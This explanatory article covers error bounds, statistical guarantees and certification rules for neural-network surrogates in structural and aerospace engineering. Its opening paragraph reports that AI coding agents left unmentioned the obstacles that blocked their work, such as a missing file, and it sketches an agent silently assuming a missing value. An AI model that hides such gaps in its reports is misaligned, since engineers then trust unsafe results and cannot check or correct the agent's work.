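In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The finding isn't specific to engineering, but it matters there because an agent can often get around an obstacle by making an assumption.

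Suppose the file with the bar's weight is missing, and the agent uses a weight of 1 without saying so. If the missing file gave a weight of 1.2, the true peak stress is 0.6 instead of 0.5. As with a mistyped load, the engineer can find this error only by comparing the input the solver used with the specification.

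## Proving an error bound for a trained network

The Prager–Synge inequality and the fixed-point test apply to any approximate solution, whatever produced it. An engineer can therefore take a trained network's output and try to prove a bound on its distance from the exact solution. This requires the network to output the whole solution, such as the displacement along the bar, not just a peak stress.

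### From residual to error

The usual procedure has three steps.

1. Make the network satisfy the boundary conditions, or bound how far it misses them. For the bar, multiplying the network's output by x(1 − x) makes it exactly zero at both ends.
2. Find a number that the residual can't exceed anywhere in the region, including between the sample points.
3. Multiply that number by a stability constant, which limits how large an error a given residual can cause. The constant depends on the equation and the region, not on the network.

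For the bar, let e = u − v be the error of a candidate v. Its residual r = 1 + v″ equals −e″, so e is the displacement that the unbalanced load r would cause on its own. Multiplying by e and integrating by parts gives

∫₀¹ e′² dx = ∫₀¹ r e dx.

The right-hand side is at most the root mean square of r times that of e. For a function that is zero at both ends, the root mean square is at most 1/π times that of its slope. Therefore

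energy norm of the error ≤ (1/π) × root mean square of r.

The displacement error has a similar limit, (1/8) × the largest |r|, with the same constant as in the finite difference method.

The function that satisfied the bar's equation at all 17 collocation points still gave twice the true stress. Its residual is −25.3 sin(16πx), with a root mean square of 17.9.

| Quantity and method | True error | Bound |
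|---|---|---|
| Energy norm, from the residual | 0.355 | 5.69 |
| Energy norm, from the equilibrated stress 0.55 − x | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Largest displacement error, from the residual | 0.01 | 3.16 |

The first bound is valid but 16 times too large. Its constant, 1/π, allows for the worst case, a residual that pushes the whole bar in one direction. This residual changes direction every sixteenth of the bar, so most of its effect cancels. The equilibrated stress gives a much better bound because it is calculated by summing the load along the bar, which accounts for the cancellation. Either bound would lead an engineer to reject this function, even though its training loss was zero.

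Even a proof that the displacement was within 0.01 would not protect the bar, because the stress is off by 0.503.

### Between the sample points

Step 2 needs a limit on how fast the residual can change. For the function above, the slope of the residual is never more than 1,270. Every point of the bar is within 1/32 of one of the 17 samples, where the residual is zero, so the residual can't exceed 1,270/32, or 39.7. The true maximum is 25.3. With a hundred times as many samples, the bound on the residual falls to 25.7.

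The limit on a network's slope has to come from its weights. Multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices is quick, but can give a limit far above the true slope. For example, the network 100 max(0, x) − 99 max(0, x) never has a slope above 1, but adding the absolute values of the weights 100 and −99 gives a limit of 199. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated such limits for networks that solved a heat equation in three dimensions to within 10⁻⁶ at the test points. They got values from 198 to 5,357, while the slope of the exact solution is at most about 3.

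Haugen and colleagues get sharper limits by working on one small cell at a time. For example, the unit max(0, z) with z = 3x − 1 has a slope of exactly 3 throughout a cell of width 0.1 centred on x = 0.5. There, z is 0.5 at the centre and changes by at most 0.15 within the cell, so it stays positive. On a cell of the same width centred on x = 0.35, z is only 0.05 at the centre and may change sign, so the slope could be 0 or 3. The algorithm carries these limits from each layer to the next.

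### A worked case for the heat equation

The main example is a rod from x = −1 to x = 1 with both ends held at zero temperature and a starting temperature of sin(πx). The temperature u follows the heat equation ∂u/∂t = κ ∂²u/∂x² with κ = 1/π², and the exact solution is e⁻ᵗ sin(πx). The network has two hidden layers of 100 units, and each unit cubes the positive part of its input. Multiplying the network's output by 1 − x² makes it zero at both ends.

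For this equation, the stability estimate is

largest error over time ≤ (√d/(π√κ)) × ‖residual‖ + ‖initial mismatch‖,

where d is the number of variables including time, and each norm is the square root of an integrated square. Here the factor in front of the residual is √2. It doesn't grow with time, because heat flow smooths errors out.

Both norms are integrals, which the computer has to approximate. It divides space and time into square cells of width ε, squares the residual at the centre of each cell and multiplies by the cell's area. The error in one cell is at most

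√2 ε³ × (largest |r| in the cell) × (largest slope of r in the cell),

and the derivative bounds supply the last two factors. The table gives the results for the residual. The numbers of cells follow from the widths.

| Cell width | Cells | Squared norm of residual | Its error is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 50 million | 13.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.0001 | 200 million | 13.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
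| 0.000025 | 3.2 billion | 13.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last row took about 10 hours on one graphics processor, while a laptop can compute the others. The extra work lowers the error bound only slightly, since the residual adds at most 0.0064 to it with the coarsest cells and 0.0053 with the finest.

The initial condition is more puzzling. Haugen and colleagues report a squared mismatch of 1.025, accurate to within 0.005, but don't add the two parts, which sum to about 1.02. The exact solution has a norm of only 1 at the start. A loose bound can't explain this, because the initial mismatch is exactly the error at time zero. Taken at face value, the result means the network is useless.

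That figure is probably wrong. Two other integrals reported for the same network match those of an accurate network to within 0.3%. Leaving out the factor 1 − x² when calculating the mismatch of an accurate network would give 1.008, so the figure may come from a similar mistake. Verification programs can contain mistakes like any other program. This one would lead an engineer to reject a good network, but a mistake in the opposite direction would be dangerous because it could lead the engineer to accept a bad one.

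The method handles first derivatives for networks of any depth, but second and third derivatives only for networks with two hidden layers. The heat equation needs third derivatives because its residual contains a second derivative and the integration error depends on the slope of the residual. The equation for a bending beam contains a fourth derivative, so it would need the fifth. The exact formula has 5 groups of terms for a third derivative and 52 for a fifth, and the computer has to expand it again at every layer. The integration bounds also omit rounding error, so a strict proof would need interval arithmetic.

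To certify a network to a chosen tolerance, the program halves the cells until the total error bound falls below that tolerance. If the formulas and code are correct, the program never certifies a network whose error exceeds the tolerance. But it may run forever on a network that is accurate enough, because the bound can stay above the tolerance even when the error is below it. Haugen and colleagues prove that the program will eventually certify some network in a sequence if part of the sequence converges to the exact solution, including its second derivatives in space. Training is not guaranteed to produce such a sequence.

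### Bounds for several equations

Mukherjee and colleagues apply the same three steps to more kinds of problems. They bound the residual with existing tools for neural networks, such as autoLiRPA, which carries ranges of values through the layers, and dReal, which searches for a point that violates a proposed limit.

| Problem | Certified bound | Reference error | Ratio | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
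| Poisson equation, unit square | 0.0040 | 0.0018 | 2.2 | 45 min |
| Wave equation, one space dimension | 0.00047 | 0.00025 | 1.9 | 37 min |
| Allen–Cahn equation (nonlinear), one space dimension | 0.041 | 0.022 | 1.9 | 50 min |
| Linear elasticity, unit square | 0.0155 | 0.0106 | 1.5 | 83 min |

These ratios are very good. The calculation for the Poisson equation is as simple as the one for the bar. The largest residual is 0.0321, the stability constant is again 1/8, and the boundary error adds 0.00002. The bound is fairly tight partly because the chosen load pushes the whole square in one direction. The elasticity result needs some caution. The problem requires the solution to be zero at the edges, but the exact solution printed in the paper isn't, so at least one formula must contain a misprint.

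Most of the networks were also simpler than a typical PINN. In all but the Allen–Cahn case, Mukherjee and colleagues chose the hidden weights at random and fitted only the last layer, using linear least squares.

The accuracy is modest for the effort. The exact solution of the Poisson problem never exceeds 0.051, and the certified error is 8% of that. An ordinary finite difference calculation with 49 interior points solves the same problem in a fraction of a second, with an error of 0.0007 at those points.

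For ordinary differential equations, in which the unknown depends on time alone, the bounds were much looser. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear example, over one unit of time. Across five settings of the equation's one parameter, the bound was between 54 and 363 times the reference error. The bounds are loose because the stability constant grows like e^(LT) over a time T, where L limits how fast two nearby solutions can separate. With L = 5 and T = 2, the constant is already in the thousands, and Mukherjee and colleagues call such a bound practically useless.

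### Growth constants with a sign

The actual error often doesn't grow exponentially, even when the bound does. Suppose a hot part cools according to u′ = −u, and a network's residual never exceeds 0.001. The usual constant L doesn't account for the minus sign, so the bound grows like eᵗ and reaches 22 after 10 units of time. Solutions of this equation move closer together over time, and a calculation that keeps the sign gives a bound of 0.001.

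Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, use constants of this kind, which may be negative. They also prove a lower bound on the error. If solutions separate at a rate of at least ℓ, and the residual is at most δ, then

error at time t ≥ e^(ℓt) × initial error − δ(e^(ℓt) − 1)/ℓ.

For u′ = u, a network that starts 0.01 away from the right value and has a residual of at most 0.001 must be off by between 0.18 and 0.22 after 3 units of time. The lower bound tells an engineer that the network itself is inaccurate, and that a sharper proof could not bring the error bound below 0.18.

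If the network satisfies the initial condition exactly, this lower bound is zero and gives no information. For linear equations, Huseynov and colleagues avoid this by using the sign of the residual as well as its size. The constants hold only in a limited region, so the engineer has to show that both the network's solution and the exact one stay inside it.

### Trapping the solution between two networks

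*Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) avoids growth constants. If a function starts at or above the exact solution of u′ = f(t, u), and its slope at every point is at least the value of f there, then under mild conditions the solution stays at or below it. A function with the opposite properties gives a lower bound.

Suppose the cooling part starts at u = 1, and a network proposes v = 1 − t + 0.4t² for times up to 1. The residual v′ + v is 0.4t² − 0.2t, which lies between −0.025 and 0.2. Adding 0.025 to v makes the residual non-negative everywhere, so v + 0.025 is an upper limit. A lower limit needs a residual that is never positive. Subtracting 0.2 from v achieves this, but so does subtracting 0.1t, which gives a tighter limit. At t = 1, the solution therefore lies between 0.3 and 0.425. The exact value is 0.368.

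Finding a good shape for such a band is hard in general, so Tanaka and Yatabe train two more networks to do it. Each network's output is between 0 and a chosen tolerance. They subtract one output from the approximate solution and add the other. A program then divides the time span into 100 pieces and uses interval arithmetic to check the sign of both residuals on each piece. If the result is unclear, it halves the piece and checks again.

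In tests on the logistic equation, a model of population growth, the method succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts with a tolerance of 1/64 after the longest training. The success rate fell to between 13% and 25% with a tolerance of 1/128, and no attempt succeeded with 1/256, probably because the original network wasn't accurate enough. Ordinary PINN training often settled on a completely wrong solution to this simple equation, an error the check is designed to catch.

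Training the band took 3 to 15 minutes on an ordinary processor, and checking it took a few seconds. The method even worked for u′ = t² + u², whose solution becomes infinite. Tanaka and Yatabe proved that the solution starting from zero does so at a time between 1.9375 and 2.005. But all three of their examples have a single unknown. With several unknowns, a solution may cross one limit because of the value of another unknown, so the argument needs extra conditions.

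### Awkward shapes

Engineers may prefer a network when a part is hard to mesh, but the sharper error bounds usually require a mesh. In *A Posteriori Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025) replace the part with simpler shapes. As in the reduced basis method, they measure the residual by the most work that the unbalanced forces can do on a displacement of norm 1. A rectangle that contains the part allows more displacements, so the maximum over it is at least as large and gives an upper bound on the residual's size. A rectangle inside the part allows fewer displacements and gives a lower bound.

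For the 17-point function, extending the bar to length 1.25, with no residual in the added piece, gives a maximum of 0.421. Using only the upper half of the bar gives 0.251. The true energy error, 0.355, lies between these lower and upper bounds, and the upper bound is much tighter than the 5.69 obtained from the root mean square.

Ernst and colleagues tested upper and lower error bounds on a saw-blade shape made of two materials, a square with a notch of varying angle, and a time-dependent problem on a region shaped like Arkansas. The lower bounds were fairly sharp. For the notched square, the upper bound was about 10 times too large and barely changed with the angle. For the saw blade, the upper bound could be 10 times too large, and replacing the shape with a rectangle made it about 10 times larger still.

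The upper bounds aren't strictly guaranteed either. Ernst and colleagues searched for the maximum using finite elements with about 250,000 unknowns. Such a mesh can't represent every displacement, so the computed maximum may be slightly too low. The older equilibrated bounds have the same limitation when they are computed on a reference mesh.

The table compares the five methods.

| Method | Tested on | What the user needs | Tightness | Cost of the check |
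|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haugen and colleagues | heat equation, one space dimension | a network with two hidden layers | unclear, because of the initial condition | up to 10 GPU hours |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | several equations on simple regions | a stability constant | 1.5 to 2.2 times the error in the four cases above, 54 to 363 for Van der Pol | 37 to 83 minutes for those four |
| Huseynov and colleagues | ordinary differential equations | growth constants for a known region | depends on those constants | mainly an integral over time |
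| Tanaka and Yatabe | single ordinary differential equations | two more trained networks | within 1/64 for the logistic equation | 3 to 15 minutes of training, then seconds |
| Ernst and colleagues | linear equations on awkward flat shapes | simple shapes inside and outside the part | upper bound often 10 or more times too large | 0.15 to 1.8 seconds for the upper bound |

### From a unit square to an aircraft wing

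These examples are all far simpler than a wing. The first obstacle to checking a wing is the number of dimensions. Haugen and colleagues needed 50 million cells for their coarsest check in one space dimension. The same cell width in three space dimensions would take 5 × 10¹⁵ cells. Varying the cell size would reduce this number, but it would still rise steeply with each added dimension.

The shape of a wing causes a more basic problem, because real structures have inner corners where the exact solution isn't smooth. On an L-shaped section, a smooth network that is zero on the boundary can get as close as desired to the exact solution in the energy norm. But its root-mean-square residual generally stays above a fixed positive number no matter how close it gets, so the simple residual bound can never certify a small error there. Equilibrated stresses and the measure that Ernst and colleagues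 use both avoid this difficulty, but they require solving a further problem.

For linear elastic parts of a wing, it is at least feasible to obtain the stability constants. Huseynov and colleagues cite work by Guo and Haghighat that uses the constitutive relation error to check networks for elasticity problems. Constitutive relation error is the engineering name for the distance between an equilibrated stress and the computed one, so the Prager–Synge theory applies. The engineer would still need to convert the energy bound into a bound on a local stress, and this conversion can make the bound much larger.

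An error bound is far harder to prove for the air around the wing. Near the surface, the air's speed relative to the wing can fall from 100 metres per second to zero within a centimetre, a gradient of 10,000 per second. Ignoring viscous damping, the standard energy estimate allows an error to grow at half that rate, or about 150-fold every millisecond. After a hundredth of a second, the allowed growth exceeds a factor of 10²¹. The actual error may grow much more slowly, but nobody has a general way to prove that it does. Ernst and colleagues leave nonlinear equations to future work.

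### Is the network still fast?

Whether a certified network saves time depends on how often the engineer has to repeat the check. Mukherjee and colleagues needed 45 minutes to certify one solution to a problem on a square, which a standard solver can solve almost instantly. For a single problem like that, a certified network has no speed advantage.

A network is easier to justify when it covers many designs. In the examples by Ernst and colleagues, evaluating the network took 0.002 to 0.07 seconds on a graphics processor. Computing the upper bound on ordinary processors took 12 to 84 times as long. For the saw blade, training took 1,242 seconds and used 49 finite element solutions. The number of designs needed before the network saves time overall depends on how long a finite element run takes.

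| Time for one finite element run | Designs needed without the check | Designs needed with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | about 670 | about 730 |
| 0.2 seconds | about 6,300 | about 33,000 |

The lower row may be more realistic. The check solves a finite element problem with 250,000 unknowns in 0.16 seconds, so a direct solution of the same size would probably take about as long once someone had made the mesh. In that case, the network mainly saves the work of meshing.

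A fair comparison with a standard solver also has to use the network's certified error, because the safety decision depends on it. If the network's bound is 10 times its actual error, the standard solver only has to match the bound. In two dimensions, a first-order method can do that with a hundredth of the elements it would need to match the actual error.

Designs that differ only in stiffness can share some of the work. Whether a stress balances the load depends on the load and the shape of the part, not on its stiffness. For the bar with a softer or stiffer lower half, every stress of the form c − x is in equilibrium, and a one-line formula gives the best c for each stiffness. For a more complicated part, an engineer could prepare a set of equilibrated stresses once and combine them for each new material. The check would then take little more than an integral over the part. Changing the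 shape would require new stresses and remove most of the saving.

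## Statistical guarantees and solvers that take over when a check fails

Many surrogates don't output enough information to prove an error bound. A network that predicts only a peak stress, for example, has no residual. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a surrogate for vehicle aerodynamics that predicts values only on the vehicle's surface. Its average error was moderate, but its error for some vehicle shapes was much larger. An engineer can still compare such a network with a trusted solver on new cases and draw statistical conclusions about its error on the next case. If the network's output can be checked, the engineer can use the answers that pass and run the solver when the check fails.

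### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's known errors to put a band around its next prediction. For example, an engineer might want a band around a network's prediction of peak stress in rods of varying weight and stiffness, with the band containing the right value 90% of the time.

1. Set aside some rods that played no part in training, here nine, and calculate their peak stresses with a trusted solver. These are the calibration cases.
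2. Record the size of the network's error for each rod. Say the errors are 0.004, 0.006, 0.009, 0.011, 0.012, 0.015, 0.019, 0.024 and 0.031.
3. For n calibration cases and an allowed failure rate α, calculate k = (1 − α)(n + 1) and round up. Here k is 0.9 × 10 = 9.
4. Take the kth smallest error, 0.031.
5. Add and subtract it from each new prediction. A prediction of 0.43 becomes a band from 0.399 to 0.461, so the engineer couldn't approve that rod against a limit of 0.45.

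If the new rod comes from the same source as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The error exceeds 0.031 only if it is the largest of the ten, so the probability is one in ten. This holds for any equation and any network, though a poor network gets a wide band. For 99% coverage, k would be 10, but there are only nine calibration errors, so the band would be infinite. The engineer would need at least 99 calibration cases to get a finite band.

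The band is guaranteed to contain the solver's value with probability at least 1 − α, provided the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This probability is an average over random draws of both the calibration cases and the new case. If the nine rods happen to be easy, the band will be too narrow for most later rods. Stent and Boullé (2026), in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, give the distribution of the coverage achieved by a particular calibration set. With nine cases, there is a 13% chance that coverage is below 80%. With 500 cases, it usually lies between 87% and 93%.

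The guarantee is also an average over many rods, so it may not hold for this particular one. Suppose nine rods in ten are thick, and the band always contains the stress in the thick rods but never the stress in the thin ones. The coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but an engineer who works only with thin rods gets a wrong band every time. The band is also built to contain the solver's value rather than the true stress, so it doesn't account for the solver's mesh error.

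### Bands around a whole solution

Stent and Boullé extend the method to networks that predict a whole field, such as the pressure at every point. A second network predicts the size of the first one's error at each point. For each calibration case, the program finds the smallest factor by which it can multiply the predicted errors so that the band contains the solution at 90% of the grid points. It then chooses the kth smallest of these factors. With probability at least 90%, the band for a new case contains the solution on at least 90% of the grid.

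Such a band could miss the tenth of the grid that matters most, such as the whole top tenth of the bar, where the pull is greatest. Stent and Boullé note that other methods cover every grid point at once, but the band must then be wide enough for the worst location and may be too wide to be informative.

They tested their method on water seeping through porous ground, with 500 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, and repeated the random split 3,000 times. Coverage varied around 90%, as the theory predicts. An earlier method covered about 98%, but its bands were 1.16 to 2.37 times as wide. On a harder flow problem, the network's relative error was about 13%, and coverage was still on target. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (Chin, 2026) reports 89.1% coverage for steady heat conduction, against a target of 90%.

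Stent and Boullé took networks calibrated on coarse grids for the seepage problem and evaluated them directly on the finest grid. Coverage was zero for every coarse grid they tried, even though the physical problem was the same. Interpolating the coarse results worked better, but reached the target coverage only from a grid of 84 by 84 points.

### When the operating conditions change

The guarantee also fails under new operating conditions. If the quadratic curve fitted earlier to the bar with a softer or stiffer lower half were calibrated on stiffnesses between 1 and 2, it would get a margin of at most 0.001. At a stiffness of 0.1, the curve is 0.073 too low, and the narrow band around it would not reveal the error.

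*Adapting neural operators for mechanics decisions under changing operating conditions* (Jha, Enakoutsa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a separate check could detect such failures. The network predicted how a small platform on soft magnetic supports moves and deforms. In the training range, its median error was under 1% of the tolerance. With softer material and larger sideways forces, the median error rose to 115% of the tolerance, and 21 of 30 predictions had errors above the tolerance.

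The check estimated each prediction's error from the residual and the distance to known cases, then added a margin set on calibration data. It accepted only two of the 30 predictions, one of which was wrong, and rejected eight of the nine accurate ones. Retraining the network on 16 more finite element loading sequences reduced the median error to 14% of the tolerance, but didn't make the check consistently reliable.

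### How many tests are enough?

If a network fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−pn) for small p. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n tests without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If one of the n tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

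| Failure rate to support | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

The exact formula gives 59 tests for a failure rate of 5%, a number that also appears in the 95/95 rule for reactors.

*Safety of NN Controlled Systems* (Claviere, 2020) cites, as an example of an aviation requirement, that a catastrophic failure must have a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Showing this through test flights alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand processors could simulate three billion one-second cases in five weeks, but the cases would have to represent real flights extremely well. If the network always fails in a condition that occurs in one flight hour in 100 million, that condition alone causes failures at ten times the permitted rate. Running more simulations would not reveal the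 problem if the engineers had left that condition out.

### Braking distances at Airbus

Airbus engineers have a model that calculates the distance an aircraft needs to brake after landing, but such models need too much memory and computing time to run on board. Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, describes small neural networks that could replace the model. Overestimating the distance is safer than underestimating it, so *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, by Ducoffe and two colleagues, calls a network safe if its estimate is higher than the reference model's with high probability.

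Airbus trained the networks on 544,000 results from the reference model. With ordinary training, the network was accurate on average but underestimated the distance in 55% of test cases. A loss function that penalised underestimates more heavily reduced this only to 53%.

The remedy was to add a fixed distance to every prediction, just large enough to remove all underestimates among 181,000 calibration cases. In another 181,000 test cases, at most one prediction was an underestimate, for an estimated rate of at most 10⁻⁵. The guaranteed rate is at most 4 × 10⁻⁴, with a 10⁻⁹ probability that the guarantee is false because the calibration set was unrepresentative.

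The ranking argument behind conformal prediction gives a tighter limit. The chance that the shifted network's failure rate exceeds ε is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, even though the engineers chose the shift from the same n cases. Setting this bound to 10⁻⁹ gives ε = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Airbus's inequality is looser because it covers every possible shift at once.

The shift raised the networks' mean squared error from between 5 and 6 to between 94 and 142, so the typical error became four to five times as large. The lowest error after the shift came from a network trained with the shift already included in its loss. A crew relying on a shifted network would get more unnecessary warnings that a runway is too short.

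A rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ still allows one underestimate in 2,500 landings, and the rate holds only if real landings resemble the calibration cases. If the failures are concentrated on short, wet runways, an airline that uses many such runways will see a higher rate.

Ducoffe also reports an approach that guarantees an overestimate for every input. It relies on braking distance increasing with speed. If the network's output also increases with speed, and its value at 60 metres per second is at least the reference value at 61, then the network can't underestimate anywhere between those speeds. Repeating this over a grid covers the whole range, but the root-mean-square error on the training data rose from 3.3 to 446.

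### A network inside a solver

An engineer can avoid most of this uncertainty by letting a classical solver finish the calculation. The simplest way is to use the network's output as the solver's starting guess. For the bar with four elements, each sweep of the iterative solver divides the error by at least √2. Starting from zero displacement, the solver needs 40 sweeps to reduce the error to a millionth of its initial size, but it needs 27 to reach the same accuracy from a guess that is 1% off.

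A bad starting guess from a network adds sweeps but doesn't change the final answer, because the solver continues until the residual is small enough. A network can also act as a preconditioner, which is an approximate inverse of the equations. A poor preconditioner slows the solver down or prevents it from converging, but the residual still shows when to stop. In both cases the network affects only the iterative error, not the mesh error. But in nonlinear problems with several solutions, such as buckling, the starting guess can also determine which solution the solver finds, and the residual is small for all of them.

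Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers*, point out that hybrid solvers that reduce the residual by classical optimisation steps inherit the computing demands and instability of those steps. Their alternative feeds the residual back into the network, which learns to correct its answer. This method was up to ten times more accurate on one turbulent flow. However, a learned correction comes with no proof that it converges, so an engineer would still have to check the final answer.

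### Switching during a simulation

For problems that change over time, a program can switch between the network and the solver. *ANCHOR* (Roy, Nayak and Goswami, 2025) calculates the residual after each time step, divides it by the size of the solution and keeps a running average. When the average passes a threshold, the classical solver takes over for a fixed number of steps, for example ten, before the network resumes.

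In two sample runs for each of six equations, this was between 1.4 and 3.2 times as fast as the solver alone, except on the smallest problem, where it was slower. For the Navier–Stokes equations, the first run took 817 seconds instead of 1,488. The network alone needed 0.9 seconds, so the solver's corrections took almost all of the 817 seconds.

On the smallest problem, the correlation between the running average and the true error was above 0.95 in every test. But a high correlation doesn't bound the error, because an estimate that was always a tenth of the true error would have a correlation of 1. The solver also starts from the network's inaccurate state when it takes over. ANCHOR's tests used systems that lose energy over time, which helps old errors fade. According to *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026), it is an open question when such hybrids can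 provably limit the error over long times.

### A hierarchy of models

Haasdonk, Kleikamp and colleagues (2022), in *A new certified hierarchical and adaptive RB-ML-ROM surrogate model for parametrized PDEs*, combine a network with a check that does give a proof. One of their examples calculates the average temperature in a room of a building. Each query specifies 28 numbers: the conductivities of eight walls and eight doors, and the output of 12 heaters. The permitted error is 0.05. A query passes through these steps:

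1. The network predicts how to combine a small set of stored temperature patterns, which come from earlier full simulations.
2. The program calculates the residual of the combined field and from it the reduced basis bound on the error.
3. If the bound is at most 0.05, the program returns the network's answer.
4. Otherwise, it calculates the combination by solving the small reduced basis equations, and computes the bound again. If this answer passes, the program returns it and keeps it as training data for the network.
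5. If that also fails, the program runs the full solver, with 321,206 unknowns and about 1,000 time steps. It adds the result to the stored patterns, so that the reduced model can answer this query and similar ones.

The check is possible because the network predicts the whole temperature field, not just the average in the room.

Haasdonk and colleagues ran 10,000 random queries, and only the first 12 needed the full solver. The program first trained the network once it had 200 reduced basis solutions. The network's answers then passed the check in 35.9% of queries, which rose to 59.4% after a second round of training and 97.6% after a third.

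Kleikamp (2024), in *Application of an adaptive model hierarchy to parametrized optimal control problems*, applied the same design to controlling the temperature of a rod from its two ends. The learned model was a kernel method, which is simpler than a neural network.

| | Full solver | Reduced basis | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room, average time per answer | 216 s | 4.9 s | 2.1 s |
| Rod, average time per answer | 28 s | 4.6 s | 1.7 s |
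| Rod, answers out of 10,000 | 4 | 65 | 9,931 |

The average times for the room imply a total of roughly 9 hours, including 1.7 hours of training. The full solver alone would have taken 25 days, and the reduced basis model without a network about 14 hours, so most of the saving came from the reduced basis. In Kleikamp's test, the error check took most of the learned model's time, so a faster network would hardly have helped.

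In another test by Haasdonk and colleagues, an optimiser needed only 157 answers, and training the learned model took about as much time as it saved.

### Why the accuracy depends on the check

Every answer about the room was within 0.05 of the full solver's, whether the network passed the check in 36% of queries or 98%. Better training reduced the number of fallbacks and so the computing time. An untrained network would have failed nearly every check, and the reduced basis model would have answered instead, with the same guarantee.

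With an unproved check, the fraction of queries that return an accepted wrong answer is the network's failure rate multiplied by the fraction of failures that the check misses. For the magnetic platform, the network failed on 21 of 30 queries and the check missed one of those failures, so one query in 30 returned a wrong answer that the check accepted. Both rates can change with the operating conditions. A proved bound misses no failures, so no wrong answers are accepted, however often the network fails.

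However, the proof has to cover the error relative to the continuous solution, including the error from the mesh. *SL-GreenNet* (2026) accepts or rejects each answer by multiplying its residual by a stability factor, but describes the result as an estimate for the discretized problem, not a rigorous bound on the continuous field. The bound by Haasdonk and colleagues is rigorous, but like most reduced basis bounds it leaves out the full solver's mesh error, which an engineer has to add to the 0.05.

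Falling back on the full solver also takes time. A query about the room that fails both checks takes about 223 seconds, slightly longer than running the solver straight away. The delay hardly matters in a design office, but the crew of a landing aircraft can't wait for the solver, so the system needs a fallback that is already available, such as a conservative distance calculated in advance.

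## What certifying authorities accept

A company seeking approval for a product sends the authority a file of tests and calculations, and reasons to trust them. When calculations replace physical tests, engineers call this certification by analysis. Garcia (2026), in *Aeroelastic certification with EASA*, estimates that the file for a large aeroplane contains about 1,500 documents. EASA may review 40% to 70% of them, and the process typically takes five years. Reviewers therefore depend heavily on the applicant's account of how it obtained each number.

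### The file for an aircraft structure

EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020) lists what this account should contain when an applicant uses finite elements or a similar method to analyse the structure of a large aeroplane. It is a proposed certification memorandum, CM-S-014, and would not be legally binding even if finalised. EASA was still reviewing comments on it in December 2025, more than five years after the consultation, according to the agency's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda*. Garcia lists the memorandum among future developments.

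The applicant should cover six topics:

1. Verification of the software and of each calculation. A company that writes its own solver, or even a short script to process results, must verify that code itself.
2. A validation plan, preferably agreed with EASA early on, that states which tests the company will use and how closely the results should match.
3. The errors and uncertainties in both the tests and the calculations.
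4. The range of conditions that the tests support, with a justification for any calculation outside it.
5. The experience of the company and of the people who do the work.
6. Records that allow someone to retrieve or recreate the results for as long as the design is in service. The company may have to keep old computers and software for this purpose.

EASA asks applicants to show that rounding and iterative errors are very small compared with the mesh error, and then to address the mesh error by refining the mesh or the time step, for example with the grid convergence index (GCI). The memorandum sets no maximum for the mesh error. The four-element bar would fully meet the first request, because its equations have an exact solution and its whole 25% error comes from the mesh. That error would become visible only when the mesh was refined.

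Under the memorandum, computed displacements should generally be within 5% of those measured in tests, and stresses and strains within 10%, though EASA doesn't treat these as hard limits. Analysts should finish their predictions before they see the test results, so that they can't adjust the model to fit. Companies usually start with small samples of material and work up to whole components, comparing calculations with tests at each level.

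A tolerance of 10% can still allow an unsafe part to be approved. The ten-element bar's computed peak stress is exactly 10% too low, so the bar would just pass the comparison and then be approved against the limit of 0.45.

Aviation rules protect against this with a safety factor, requiring the structure of a large aeroplane to carry 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. If a designer chooses a material just strong enough for the computed stress at 1.5 times the bar's weight, the true safety factor is the material's strength divided by the true stress of 0.5.

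| Elements | Computed stress at 1.5 times the load | True safety factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5625 | 1.125 |
| 10 | 0.675 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 0.7425 | 1.485 |

Even the four-element bar would hold, but the mesh error would use up three quarters of the margin, which also has to cover weak material, poor workmanship and unexpected loads. The Sleipner wall also had a safety factor of 1.5, but its designers computed only 53% of the correct shear force. Since 1.5 × 0.53 is about 0.8, which is less than 1, the mesh error alone exceeded the margin.

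EASA acknowledges that such factors typically come from experience rather than from probability calculations. It considers them a practical way to deal with uncertainty, especially with cautious assumptions. An applicant who wants to reduce the margin or run fewer tests has to examine the uncertainties more closely.

### When a simulation replaces a test

The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular AC 20-146A (2018) explains how companies can use simulations in place of some crash tests of aircraft seats. One result is the head injury criterion, which is calculated from the deceleration of a dummy's head and must not exceed 1,000. As EASA describes the method, the simulated maximum should be within 100 units of the measured one.

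That tolerance would be risky on its own, because a simulated value of 950 could correspond to 1,050 in a test. The circular therefore also lowers the limit for simulated results by an amount that reflects the scatter in the test data. This provides a margin based on observed variation rather than a proven bound on the error.

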